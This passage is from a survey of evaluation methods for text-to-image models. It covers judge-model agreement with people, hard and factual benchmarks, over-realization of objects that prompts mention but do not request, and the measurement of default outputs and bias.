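In GenArena, Li and colleagues tested whether judge models agree better with people when comparing two images than when scoring each one alone. On pairs of generated images from GenAI-Bench, comparison raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL from 49.1 to 60.5 percent. Two other open judge models improved from 48.2 to 54.7 percent and from 50.7 to 61.9 percent.

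The improvement is real, but the result is still poor, since guessing between two images would be right half the time. Comparison worked much better for image editing, where the same Qwen3-VL model's accuracy on one test rose from 58.3 to 83.7 percent. In GenArena's most impressive result, also for editing, the ranking of models from pairwise judging had a correlation of 0.86 with LMArena's ranking, against 0.36 when images were scored one at a time. This doesn't show that pairwise judging would reproduce an arena's ranking of text-to-image models.

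### Harder tasks for the strongest models

With GenEval scores close to the maximum, *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) collects 801 prompts that the strongest models usually fail. One asks for 23 dice that add up to 131, so at least 16 of them must show a six. Like InfiHall-Bench, whose prompts had to make one family of models fail, GenOlympiad uses prompts chosen because models fail them, so low scores on it are weak evidence of how models handle everyday prompts.

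Claude Opus 5 wrote a separate scoring program for each prompt, under human instructions. The program starts with easy questions, such as whether the picture shows many dice with visible top faces. A picture that fails any of them scores zero. For the hard questions, a vision-language model draws a box around each die, checks whether the box is right and tries again if it isn't. Ordinary code then counts the boxes and adds up the numbers. The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which the picture passes every hard question, and the relaxed score gives partial credit.

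Drawing the boxes raised the judge model's agreement with people from 68.4 to 91.5 percent on 117 hard questions that needed such marks. Across 365 questions of all kinds, the full method matched the majority of three human raters 95.3 percent of the time.

| System | Strict score | Relaxed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code that draws the picture | 40.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 with prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 48.9 |
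| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 | 23.4 |

Rewriting more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's strict score. On prompts that require a calculation, such as the one about dice, the score rose from 6.5 to 55.8, so the image model's main difficulty with these prompts was working out what to draw. On spatial reasoning, the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5. GPT-6 Astra did best overall by writing a program instead of generating pixels, which makes exact counts easy, but its pictures scored lower for beauty.

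When the judge model can't place the boxes reliably, the benchmark drops the task from that image model's score. This happens more often with weaker models (across the systems tested, the share of dropped tasks had a correlation of −0.92 with the strict score), so weak and strong models are not graded on quite the same tasks. If the weak models' dropped pictures were mostly wrong, their scores are too high, and the true gap between weak and strong models may be wider than the published one.

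### How to read agreement with people

The figures for GenOlympiad's judge (95.3 percent) and DynT2I-Eval's judge (84.7 percent) are not directly comparable. GenOlympiad's judge answered narrow questions about one picture, while DynT2I-Eval's had to choose between two pictures or declare a tie.

A judge can also agree with people fairly often just by rejecting most images, if people reject most of them too. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark for prompts with negation, compared several judges with people on 600 images, of which people accepted 34.3 percent. The older model mPLUG accepted 8.8 percent and rejected 170 images that people had accepted. It agreed with people on about 69 percent of the images, but a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed on 66 percent.

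Conversely, a judge can make many mistakes and still give nearly the right total, because wrong passes and wrong failures offset each other. Qwen3-VL-32B accepted 33.5 percent of the same images, less than a percentage point from the human figure, but it wrongly passed 32 images and wrongly failed 37. A gap between average scores, like those in the GenEval audit, therefore shows only the minimum amount of disagreement.

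Even the strongest current judge models sometimes disagree. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* reports that GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 93.4 percent of statements about images, and that Claude Opus 5.5 was stricter than GPT-6 Sol. If a picture has to satisfy four statements and disagreements are independent, two judges with a 93.4 percent agreement rate would agree on all four only 76 percent of the time. Scores from different judges are therefore hard to compare even when the prompts are the same.

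### Images that match the prompt but are false

An image can match every word of its prompt and still be factually wrong. Lim and colleagues give the example of "Comb-pattern pottery BCE 8000", for which DALL-E 3 drew pottery with what could fairly be called a comb pattern, but added small circles and other decorations that the real pottery lacks. A metric based on questions drawn from the prompt would check only whether there is pottery and whether it has a comb pattern, so the image would pass despite being too inaccurate for a history teacher to use.

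A picture can also be false because it follows the prompt. One GenOlympiad prompt describes a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun. Compass needles point north and the sun sets roughly in the west, so a picture that follows this prompt will usually show something false. Faithfulness and factuality therefore need separate tests.

Lim and colleagues built I-HallA from five science and history textbooks. Ten graduate students chose 200 captions as prompts and used the textbooks' figures as examples of correct images, except for a few from other reliable sources. GPT-4o explained what made each figure correct and what was wrong with a DALL-E 3 image. It then turned the explanations into five multiple-choice questions per prompt, which the students checked and revised. To score a new image, GPT-4o looks at it and answers the questions. The score is the share of answers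 that match the key, and a stricter version requires all five to match.

| Images | Science: average | Science: all five right | History: average | History: all five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Textbook figures | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.53 |

The textbook figures pass the strict test only about half the time, so 0.86 is a more realistic ceiling than 1. The generated images may also be unusually bad, because for each prompt and model the students made ten images and picked the one with the most obvious factual error for the dataset. The total of 1,000 generated images suggests that the scores are based on these selected images.

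The benchmark's correlation of 0.95 with human judgement is weaker evidence than it looks. The 53 participants answered questions about only ten images. Four were factual and six were known failures, so any method that could tell the two groups apart would have achieved a high correlation.

I-HallA is now too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (2025) ran it on newer models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba and concludes that the strongest already encode most of the facts the benchmark tests. Giving the models retrieved information still improved their scores.

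*T2I-FactualBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can accurately depict particular things. It covers 1,600 concepts, including the Keeshond dog, the Leaning Tower of Pisa and the Tesla Model 3, with 3,000 prompts at three levels of difficulty. The easiest prompts only name the thing, the next add an action or condition, and the hardest combine several things in one scene.

GPT-4o compares each thing in the picture with a reference photograph and gives one point each for shape, colour, texture and distinctive details. The picture's score for factual accuracy is the average fraction of points earned, so two things with 4 and 2 points out of 4 give (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Further questions check whether the requested action took place and whether the things fit together, for example whether a football is larger than a baseball. Huang and colleagues tested seven models, including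 DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1, and found much room for improvement.

Some of these errors are also failures of faithfulness, such as drawing a husky when the prompt names a Keeshond. The comparison with a single photograph can also penalise correct pictures. A Tesla Model 3 comes in several colours, but a strict judge could mark down a red one because the reference car is white.

GenExam tests image models on tasks from school and university subjects such as history, music and biology. Its strict score requires a picture to pass every question about it, and its relaxed score gives weighted partial credit. GenOlympiad adopted this scheme. According to Hu, Bell and Zheng, GPT-Image-2 has reached a strict score of 74.6 percent. GenExam, GenOlympiad and DoFaiR each cover only some of the facts that a picture can get wrong. DoFaiR, for example, tests which racial and gender groups appear in pictures of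 historical events.

### When benchmarks and votes disagree

A benchmark compares systems on a fixed set of tasks under a fixed judge, so the system that does best may not do best on other tasks. GPT-Image-2 scores 74.6 percent on GenExam and 10.2 percent on GenOlympiad, although both use the same kind of strict scoring rule.

Even the order of systems can change. Mun, Cho and Ok tested their refinement loop and three alternatives on several benchmarks, always with FLUX.2-Klein-9B as the image model:

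| Method | GenEval | GenEval 2 | UniGenBench++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 85.0 | 34.2 | 82.1 |
| Best of 32 attempts, chosen by a judge model | 96.4 | 41.6 | 82.4 |
| T2I-Copilot | 86.0 | 36.6 | 86.7 |
| RAISE | 96.3 | 52.2 | 85.9 |
| EPIC | 90.0 | 71.5 | 83.9 |

A different method scores best on each benchmark, so a developer who reported only one benchmark could make almost any of these methods look best. EPIC is far ahead on GenEval 2, whose prompts consist of the counts, attributes and relations that EPIC's checklist covers. UniGenBench++ also tests skills such as grammar and logical reasoning, and EPIC's results there do not differ significantly from any other method's.

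People noticed smaller differences than the metrics measured. On the 200 prompts of DrawBench, EPIC raised the average VQAScore from 0.856 to 0.896. Twenty-five volunteers compared its pictures with those from a single attempt. Counting ties as half, they preferred EPIC's for following the prompt 54.1 percent of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Two automatic measures of human preference rated EPIC's pictures lower than the single attempts. These results don't contradict the gain on GenEval 2, which has different prompts, but they suggest that users would notice much less improvement on other kinds of request.

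Arena votes generally favour the same models as GenOlympiad, but Nano Banana Pro is the one clear exception. It had the highest score of any image model on GenOlympiad but ranked only in the middle on the three arenas that Hu, Bell and Zheng examined. GPT-Image-2.5, which leads the public arenas, had a much lower strict score but the highest beauty rating among the systems they compared on beauty. Few arena users request details as exact as 23 dice with a particular total, and those who do may not check the total before voting.

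## Tests for content the prompt did not call for

A few newer tests check for unrequested content, which most benchmarks don't measure. The most detailed one tests for over-realization, in which a model draws something the prompt mentions but doesn't call for in the image.

### Mentioned but not requested

*When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* takes its title from Anton Chekhov's advice that a pistol hung on the wall in the first act should later go off. Image models, the team argues, fire every gun that a prompt mentions. To predict where this will happen, the team borrows a theory from linguistics, in which a sentence can describe a scene and also open other "mental spaces", such as a person's beliefs, whose contents are not part of the scene. It identifies four such situations:

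| Situation | Example prompt | What shouldn't simply appear in the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A bathroom with sinks and mirrors, "no horse anywhere in the scene" | The horse |
| A character's thoughts | A woman at a train station imagines her dead friend arriving on the next train | The friend |
| Figure of speech | "His vest is as green as a cucumber" | The cucumber |
| Hidden object | A man holds a whiteboard to his chest with "Good luck!" on the hidden side | The words |

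The test gives each picture one of four labels. For the prompt "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", they work like this:

- *Disruptive*: the coach has a tiger's head, so the picture no longer makes sense as the requested scene.
- *Silent*: a tiger appears on the team's emblem and banner, and the picture still makes sense.
- *Integrated*: the picture is a poster in which a tiger looms behind the coach, and viewers will take it as a comment on him.
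- *Withheld*: there is no tiger, and the coach simply looks fierce.

Disruptive and silent pictures count as over-realization, while integrated and withheld ones count as correct. Counting silent pictures is the most debatable choice, since many users would not mind the emblem. The team calls a silent picture a warning and reports that when an open model's picture was silent, its picture from another seed over-realized the same object 90 percent of the time. That shows the prompt reliably triggers the behaviour, but not that the emblem is a fault. Readers who don't consider silent pictures faulty can use the figures for disruptive pictures alone.

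Two people independently labelled each of 2,841 pictures. The team used these labels to develop and check a judge model, Claude Opus 5, which answers yes-or-no questions about each picture. On whether a picture was over-realized or correct, the judge agreed with the human labels with a kappa of 0.70, compared with 0.75 between the two people.

### How often models do it

The benchmark has 698 prompts: 200 negations made from templates and 498 handwritten prompts for the other situations. This table shows the percentage of pictures that the judge considered over-realized:

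| System | Negation | Thoughts | Figures of speech | Hidden objects | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2 | 61 | 51 | 69 | 43 |
| Nano Banana | 12 | 56 | 41 | 95 | 49 |
| Ideogram v3 | 8 | 53 | 32 | 83 | 41 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 43 | 73 | 39 | 75 | 53 |
| Qwen-Image | 64 | 89 | 62 | 89 | 73 |
| OmniGen2 | 51 | 86 | 45 | 81 | 61 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 34 | 87 | 40 | 78 | 54 |
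| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 64 | 84 | 61 | 76 | 68 |

The three commercial systems at the top have nearly solved the simple negations, but they are no better than the open models at keeping hidden objects out of the picture. Figures of speech mostly produce silent cases, so counting only disruptive pictures lowers their rates to between 7 and 28 percent. The rates for hidden objects are still at least 54 percent.

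Some of these objects might have appeared anyway, as a plane might in a picture of an airport. To check, the team replaced the object's name with a blank and generated the pictures again. The object appeared in at most 9 percent of the new pictures for any system and situation, so coincidence explains little of the result.

The rates are still much higher than ordinary users should expect, because a handwritten prompt was kept only if Google's Gemini had over-realized it in at least one of three pictures. This selection may have been especially unfair to Nano Banana, which is itself a Gemini model. It did worst of the eight systems on the handwritten prompts about hidden objects, but it had only the sixth-highest rate on real users' prompts about them, and four systems did worse than it on figures of speech.

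Those real prompts came from two public collections, DiffusionDB and Pick-a-Pic. Of 10,000 prompts drawn at random, 202 fitted one of the four situations, but only 3 of these involved thoughts and 8 involved hidden objects. The team searched for more of these two types, which brought the total to 397. Across the eight systems, the over-realization rates were 60 percent for negation, 51 percent for thoughts, 28 percent for figures of speech and 80 percent for hidden objects. One of the researchers then relabelled 202 of the pictures by hand and found that the judge had been slightly too strict. Correcting for this lowers the rates, in the same order, to 51, 42, 26 and 68 percent.

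The commercial systems did worse on real negations than on the templates, failing on at least 28 percent of the real ones. Users mostly wanted to remove part of the subject, such as the nose from a face or the laces from shoes, rather than exclude an unrelated object, such as a horse from a bathroom.

If 2 percent of prompts fit one of the situations and models fail on 35 to 40 percent of those, a rough estimate is that fewer than 1 picture in 100 is over-realized. The true figure is probably higher, because the search relied on words such as "hidden" or "imagines". It would miss a prompt that simply describes someone reading a letter, though the model can still turn the page towards the camera.

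### Metrics that prefer the mistake

The team also tested whether common metrics notice over-realization. It took pairs of pictures that the same open model had made from the same prompt, where one was over-realized and the other correct, and checked which one each metric scored higher. PickScore and HPSv2 are models trained on people's choices between pictures, and the judge model rated each picture's consistency with the prompt. The table shows how often the over-realized picture won:

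| Metric | All pairs | Negation | Thoughts | Figures of speech | Hidden objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 64% | 75% | 56% | 60% | 38% |
| PickScore | 66% | 72% | 67% | 60% | 50% |
| HPSv2 | 65% | 65% | 72% | 70% | 38% |
| VQAScore | 33% | 5% | 67% | 75% | 50% |
| Judge model | 12% | 0% | 27% | 33% | 17% |

A metric that ignored over-realization would choose the over-realized picture about 50 percent of the time. CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2 chose it more often, so they tend to reward over-realization. CLIPScore probably does so because the word "tiger" moves the prompt's vector towards pictures of tigers, which makes a picture with a tiger a closer match. The margin of error on the three overall figures is about 10 points either way. The preference comes from the disruptive cases; when the over-realized picture was a silent one, the three metrics chose it only 44 to 50 percent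 of the time.

VQAScore's overall figure is misleading because the metric handles negation very well but usually prefers the wrong picture for thoughts and figures of speech. The judge model's low figure is also less impressive than it looks. The judge was Claude Opus 5, which had also labeled which pictures were over-realized, so some of its success may come from agreeing with its own earlier labels.

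### Why deleting the word works

Rewriting the prompt reduced over-realization, except with hidden objects. Five open models received the original prompts and versions from two rewriters, Ideogram's Magic Prompt and the official one for Qwen-Image. When hidden objects were excluded, Ideogram's rewriter eliminated 58 percent of the over-realized cases and Qwen's eliminated 21 percent. With hidden objects, Ideogram's made almost no difference and Qwen's made all five models worse.

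The team then sorted the rewritten prompts by what had happened to the object:

| Treatment of the object in the rewritten prompt | Pictures over-realized |
|---|---|
| No longer mentioned | 2% |
| Stated to be absent | 38% |
| Still mentioned, with no instruction to show it | 60% |
| Described as visible | 84% |

Ideogram's rewriter deleted the unwanted object from 95 percent of the negations. Qwen's rewriter never deleted it, and nearly always added a statement such as "No toilet is visible in the frame". Qwen's rewriting raised the failure rate for negations on Qwen-Image from 64 to 81 percent.

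The table alone doesn't prove that deleting objects caused the improvement, because the rewriters chose which objects to delete and may have chosen the easy ones. But the blanked prompts come close to an experiment, because the team removed the object from every prompt. The open models then drew it less than 5 percent of the time.

Deleting part of a prompt can also remove something the user cared about. Without the imagined friend, the train station prompt just describes a woman waiting for a train. A picture showing the friend as a faint figure in a thought bubble would tell more of the story, but the benchmark counts both that picture and one without the friend as correct.

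Users can try to rule out the object themselves. The team tested this by adding the sentence "No … should appear in the image", with the object's name filled in, to prompts about thoughts and figures of speech. With GPT-Image-1.5, the share of pictures that showed the object fell from 89 to 14 percent for thoughts and from 57 to 8 percent for figures of speech. The open models did no better for thoughts (86 percent before, 85 percent after) and worse for figures of speech (54 percent before, 66 percent after), perhaps because the extra sentence mentions the object again. Even with GPT-Image-1.5, the user has to guess which word will lead to an unwanted object. In one example, the prompt said a student's attention "drifted like a leaf" during a lecture, and the model drew leaves and also turned the student away from the lecturer to face the camera.

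### What the generator does with the word

To find out why open models draw these objects, the team measured attention inside FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image. For each prompt, it wrote a second version that requested the object. For example, it changed "His vest is as green as a cucumber" to "His vest is green, and he holds a cucumber". The object got 83 percent as much attention when it was only mentioned as when it was requested in FLUX.1-dev, and 90 percent as much in the other two models. Words that should have kept the object out of the scene, such as "no" or "like", got less attention than ordinary words.

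The text encoder doesn't seem to cause the error in most cases. A simple classifier was trained to tell, from the encoder's vector for the object's name, whether the prompt had requested the object. It was right 81 to 100 percent of the time for negation, thoughts and figures of speech, but only 53 to 62 percent of the time for hidden objects, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Qwen-Image's encoder is also a language model, and when asked whether the object would be visible, it correctly answered no for 84 percent of the figures of speech. Qwen-Image still over-realized 62 percent of them. This suggests that the information often reaches the image generator, which doesn't use it well.

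The attention results are weaker evidence of a cause. More attention to the object's name was associated with more over-realization in all three models, but a patch of the picture might attend to "cucumber" because it is already turning into one. The team only recorded attention. Changing it during generation, as the DeLeaker experiments did for leaking properties, would be a better test.

### Objects the prompt never mentions

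The over-realization test checks only for objects that the prompt names, so it would miss an unexpected dog. To catch one, a program needs a list of what is in the picture. Qin, Cheng and colleagues (2024) build this list automatically in *Evaluating Hallucination in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. An object detector finds the main objects, and a second model describes their colours, shapes and textures and some of the relations between them. Together, these form a *scene graph*, a network of objects, attributes and relations. A language model then uses the graph to answer questions based on the prompt, and the program sorts the errors by type.

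The team tested the program on 12,000 pictures from three versions of Stable Diffusion. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of real errors the program finds with the share of its reports that are correct. With GPT-4 as the language model, F1 was 0.81 for missing objects but 0.45 for extra ones. A score of 0.45 would result, for example, if the program found 45% of the extra objects and 45% of its reports were correct. Cheaper language models scored 0.33 and 0.36 on extra objects.

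Even 0.45 is hard to interpret, because human raters reached no consensus on which unmentioned objects were acceptable, and a program can't agree well with labels that people dispute. For example, models prompted for a table also drew chairs and cutlery.

The raters' scoring scale also penalized additions lightly. A perfect picture got 7 points, one with an unmentioned object got 6, and one with missing objects got 2 or 3. It is reasonable to treat a missing bicycle as worse than an extra dog, but a picture lost one point for the dog whether it was in the background or covered half the doctor. A third apple led to no deduction, because extra objects of a requested type didn't count.

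Another approach is to compare the set of objects in the prompt with the set in the picture. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) includes a measure called "Jaccard hallucination". The Jaccard index divides the number of items that two sets share by the number that appear in either. If it were applied to objects, and the prompt named a doctor and a bicycle, a picture of a doctor, a bicycle and a dog would score 2/3, and one of a doctor alone would score 1/2. Added objects would lower the score, including ordinary background such as pavement, unless these were exempted.

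### A hundred wedding cakes

Tests that score each picture separately can't detect a default. Suppose a model makes 100 pictures for "a wedding cake" (an example from Kasaei and Rohban), and 95 of the cakes are white and tiered. Every picture shows a wedding cake, so each one is faithful to the prompt and the average score is perfect.

Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, measure such patterns with entropy. If a feature has *k* possible values and value *i* appears in a share *p*ᵢ of the pictures, the score is

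*Ĥ* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ / log₂ *k*.

The score is 0 if every picture has the same value and 1 if all the listed values are equally common. With two values on the list, "white and tiered" and "anything else", the cakes score 0.29. If the list had eight more kinds of cake that never appeared, the score for the same pictures would fall to 0.09. The score therefore depends partly on the list of values, which a language model writes in GRADE.

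GRADE covers 100 everyday concepts, with about four features for each, such as the shape of a cookie. For each concept, it uses three ordinary prompts and three odd ones, such as "a cookie in a volcano crater", and makes 100 pictures from each prompt. GPT-4o identifies the value of each feature in the pictures, and its answers matched the majority of human raters in 90 percent of 1,000 cases. Rassin and colleagues call a value a default when it appears at least 80 percent of the time. In one case, 98 percent of the cookies were round. The 12 models they tested had defaults for between 39 and 56 percent of the features.

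The models' average scores ranged from 0.64 for two early versions of Stable Diffusion and a small DeepFloyd model to 0.47 for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev. Larger models tended to produce less varied images, but the models also differed in training data and design, so size may not be the reason.

Rassin and colleagues trace the defaults to training captions that leave the feature out. For three older models, they took training captions that mentioned a concept without specifying the feature, and compared the original pictures with ones the models generated from the same captions. The two sets were about equally varied (0.62 to 0.68 for the models and 0.64 to 0.65 for the data), and the same values tended to be common in both. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't show why newer models vary less, since the comparison covered only older ones.

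### Variety that comes from mistakes

A model can look varied because it is bad at following prompts. In GRADE's results, the models that most often failed to show the requested concept also produced the most varied pictures. GRADE discards a picture if no listed value fits it, so these failures don't add variety directly. But a model that follows prompts loosely may also be more likely to draw, for example, a cookie with an unusual shape.

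Another benchmark shows a similar pattern with a different measure. *OneIG-Bench* (2025) uses DreamSim to compare every pair of pictures from the same prompt, and its diversity score is 1 minus their average similarity. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports these results:

| Model | Agreement with the prompt | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 0.553 | 0.365 |
| BLIP3-o | 0.711 | 0.229 |
| Lumina-Image 2.0 | 0.819 | 0.216 |
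| GPT Image 1 | 0.851 | 0.151 |
| Nucleus-Image | 0.861 | 0.193 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.882 | 0.197 |

Janus-Pro's pictures are the most varied and the least faithful to the prompt. If it includes a requested bicycle in only half of its pictures, they will differ more from one another, which raises its diversity score. More diversity doesn't always mean less faithfulness, since Qwen-Image beats GPT Image 1 on both measures. A similarity score also doesn't show what varies, so a hundred pictures of white, tiered cakes in different rooms could score well for diversity.

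*DIMCIM* (2025) looks at specific features, as GRADE does, but also separates what a model draws by default from what it can draw when asked. To test the default, it uses vague prompts such as "The dog plays in the grass" and scores each picture against a list of possible attributes with VQAScore. A model that never draws a black dog from that prompt might still draw one on request, in which case a user who noticed the omission could fix it by adding a word.

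### Finding defaults that nobody listed

A researcher who checks only gender and skin colour will miss other biases, such as a model making every cake white. *OpenBias* (D'Incà et al., 2024) therefore has a language model propose what to check. According to the survey *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), the language model names possible biases for each caption, then lists the possible values and writes a question for each bias. The image model then makes several pictures from different random noise, and a question-answering model counts the answers.

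This approach can only find biases that the language model suggests. In a test described in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), people looked at a prompt and ten possible biases and chose those that might affect the pictures. They agreed with 90 percent of GPT-3's suggestions. But GPT-3 had suggested only 54 percent of the biases that people chose, compared with 87 percent of the social ones, such as gender. It was therefore more likely to miss biases such as a tendency to draw white cakes than biases such as a tendency to draw male doctors.

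The program that examines the pictures can also miss details. On its own test set, *AutoDebias* (2025) reports 31.1 percent accuracy for OpenBias and 91.6 percent for a vision-language model that examines the pictures without fixed categories. The test set included details such as spiky hair and sleeve tattoos, which OpenBias was not designed to detect, so the gap partly reflects the choice of test.

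Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025), in *MineTheGap*, avoid listing features at all. A language model writes variations of the prompt that cover its plausible meanings, and CLIP measures the similarity *S*ᵢⱼ between variation *i* and picture *j*. The score is

½ ( *Q*{maxⱼ *S*ᵢⱼ} + *Q*{maxᵢ *S*ᵢⱼ} ) / mean(*S*),

where *Q* takes a low percentile and a lower score means more bias. The first term is low if some variations have no good match among the pictures. If one variation is "a chocolate wedding cake" and all the pictures show white ones, its best match will be poor. The second term is low if some pictures match none of the variations. For "a photo of a nurse", the method found that the tested models drew mostly women, but also that Stable Diffusion 2.1 mostly made black-and-white pictures and that FLUX.1-schnell often added face masks.

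To validate the score, Cohen and colleagues used it to rank professions by how biased their generated pictures were, then compared the ranking with the gender imbalance in US labour statistics. The correlation was 0.72, slightly better than the 0.68 of an earlier method designed for social biases. With two alternatives to CLIP as the similarity model, it was 0.63 and 0.62, so the advantage depends on that choice. The check also relies on the image model being most skewed for the professions with the most skewed US workforce. If a developer had corrected the model for some professions, an accurate score would agree less well with the labour statistics.

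### Defaults that override a request

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,831 sets of three prompts to test whether users can override a model's defaults. In each set, one prompt leaves a feature open, one requests the stereotype and one requests its opposite. Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and still drew a man in every sampled picture when the prompt was "a woman mover helping with relocation".

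When the prompt left the feature open, 52 percent of Qwen-Image's pictures showed the stereotype and 5 percent showed the opposite. With a stricter judge model, the figures were 37 and 3.5 percent. The team kept only the 1,831 of 4,705 sets in which Qwen-Image already tended to show the stereotype, and this selection raised the rates, as it did for the handwritten over-realization prompts.

The comparison between requests is more informative. Qwen-Image followed 72 percent of the requests for the stereotype and 48 percent of the requests for its opposite. In the sets where all three of its pictures from the open prompt had shown the stereotype, it followed 97 and 54 percent. In those sets, 31 percent of the pictures that should have shown the opposite showed the stereotype instead. Stable Diffusion 3 had a similar pattern. A strong default therefore suggests that the model may also contradict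 the prompt, but Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the default need not be the cause. For example, having few pictures of female movers in the training data could by itself produce both the default and the failed requests.

The team also tried to weaken the defaults by having a language model rewrite the open prompts. The pictures received a score from 0 to 100 that combined low bias with agreement with the prompt. This score fell by 0.8 points when the model had to identify the stereotype itself, and rose by 8.6 points when the team specified which stereotype to avoid. However, the same model rewrote the prompts and scored the pictures. When a separate judge rescored a sample, the pictures still showed less bias, but the combined score did not improve significantly.

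### Who decides what a prompt implies

All of these tests depend on a judgement about what the prompt implies. If "a table" implies chairs, the chairs are not additions, and if "a wedding cake" implies white icing, the 95 cakes are correct. It can even be unclear whether a prompt leaves something open. When Dai and colleagues showed four language models the prompts meant to leave the feature open, one prompt at a time, the models agreed that it was open in only 74 to 89 percent of cases.

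The simplest test is to ask people, but how well they agree depends on the type of case. The two annotators in the over-realization study agreed closely about negation (a kappa of 0.88) and much less about thoughts (0.49). One prompt described a woman making breakfast and wondering what her cat was doing at her parents' house, and the picture showed a framed photograph of a cat on the counter. One annotator thought this was a good way to show an absent cat, and the other thought the cat should not have appeared. For 266 of the 2,841 pictures, one annotator considered the picture over-realized and the other considered it correct.

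A judge model applies its standard more consistently and at much lower cost, but the standard still reflects particular people's judgments. The over-realization team revised its judge's questions until the answers agreed better with the annotators, so the judge approximates the annotators' view of the cat. When a language model instead generates its own list of the features of a cookie that could vary, the list reflects its training data and its developer's preferences, which outsiders usually can't inspect.

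The third option is to compare the pictures with a reference distribution, which replaces arguments about single pictures with an argument about proportions. GRADE can do this with the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares. Suppose that the shares of white, tiered cakes in three possible references were as follows (the last two are invented):

| Reference | White and tiered | Distance from the model's 95% |
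|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of both groups | 50% | 0.45 |
| Pictures in the training data | 90% | 0.05 |
| Weddings around the world | 40% | 0.55 |

The model matches its training data almost perfectly but is badly skewed relative to the world's weddings. Requiring equal shares leads to odd demands, though it may look neutral. One of GRADE's questions is about the species of a bear, and a perfect score would require as many sloth bears as grizzlies. Cohen and colleagues say that the distribution people expect is unknown and use a language model's variations in its place, which reintroduces the judge model in another form. Dai and colleagues set no target and write that their labels "do not define a correct demographic mix".

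Each of these rules depends on someone's taste, whether the annotators', the model developer's or that of whoever picked the reference, but this matters more for some tests than for others. Hardly anyone would dispute that a horse is an error in a bathroom that was supposed to have none. Researchers can also measure a default without deciding whether it is bad. They can report that 95 of 100 wedding cakes were white and tiered, and taste comes in when they turn that count into a score.

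The taste of the person who wrote the prompt should count most, but none of these tests measures it. The benchmark prompts did not come from users. Users did write the prompts from DiffusionDB and Pick-a-Pic, but a judge model and one of the researchers labeled the new pictures. A study in which people marked the unwanted content in pictures made from their own prompts would avoid much of this problem, although its results might not apply to other people who typed the same words.
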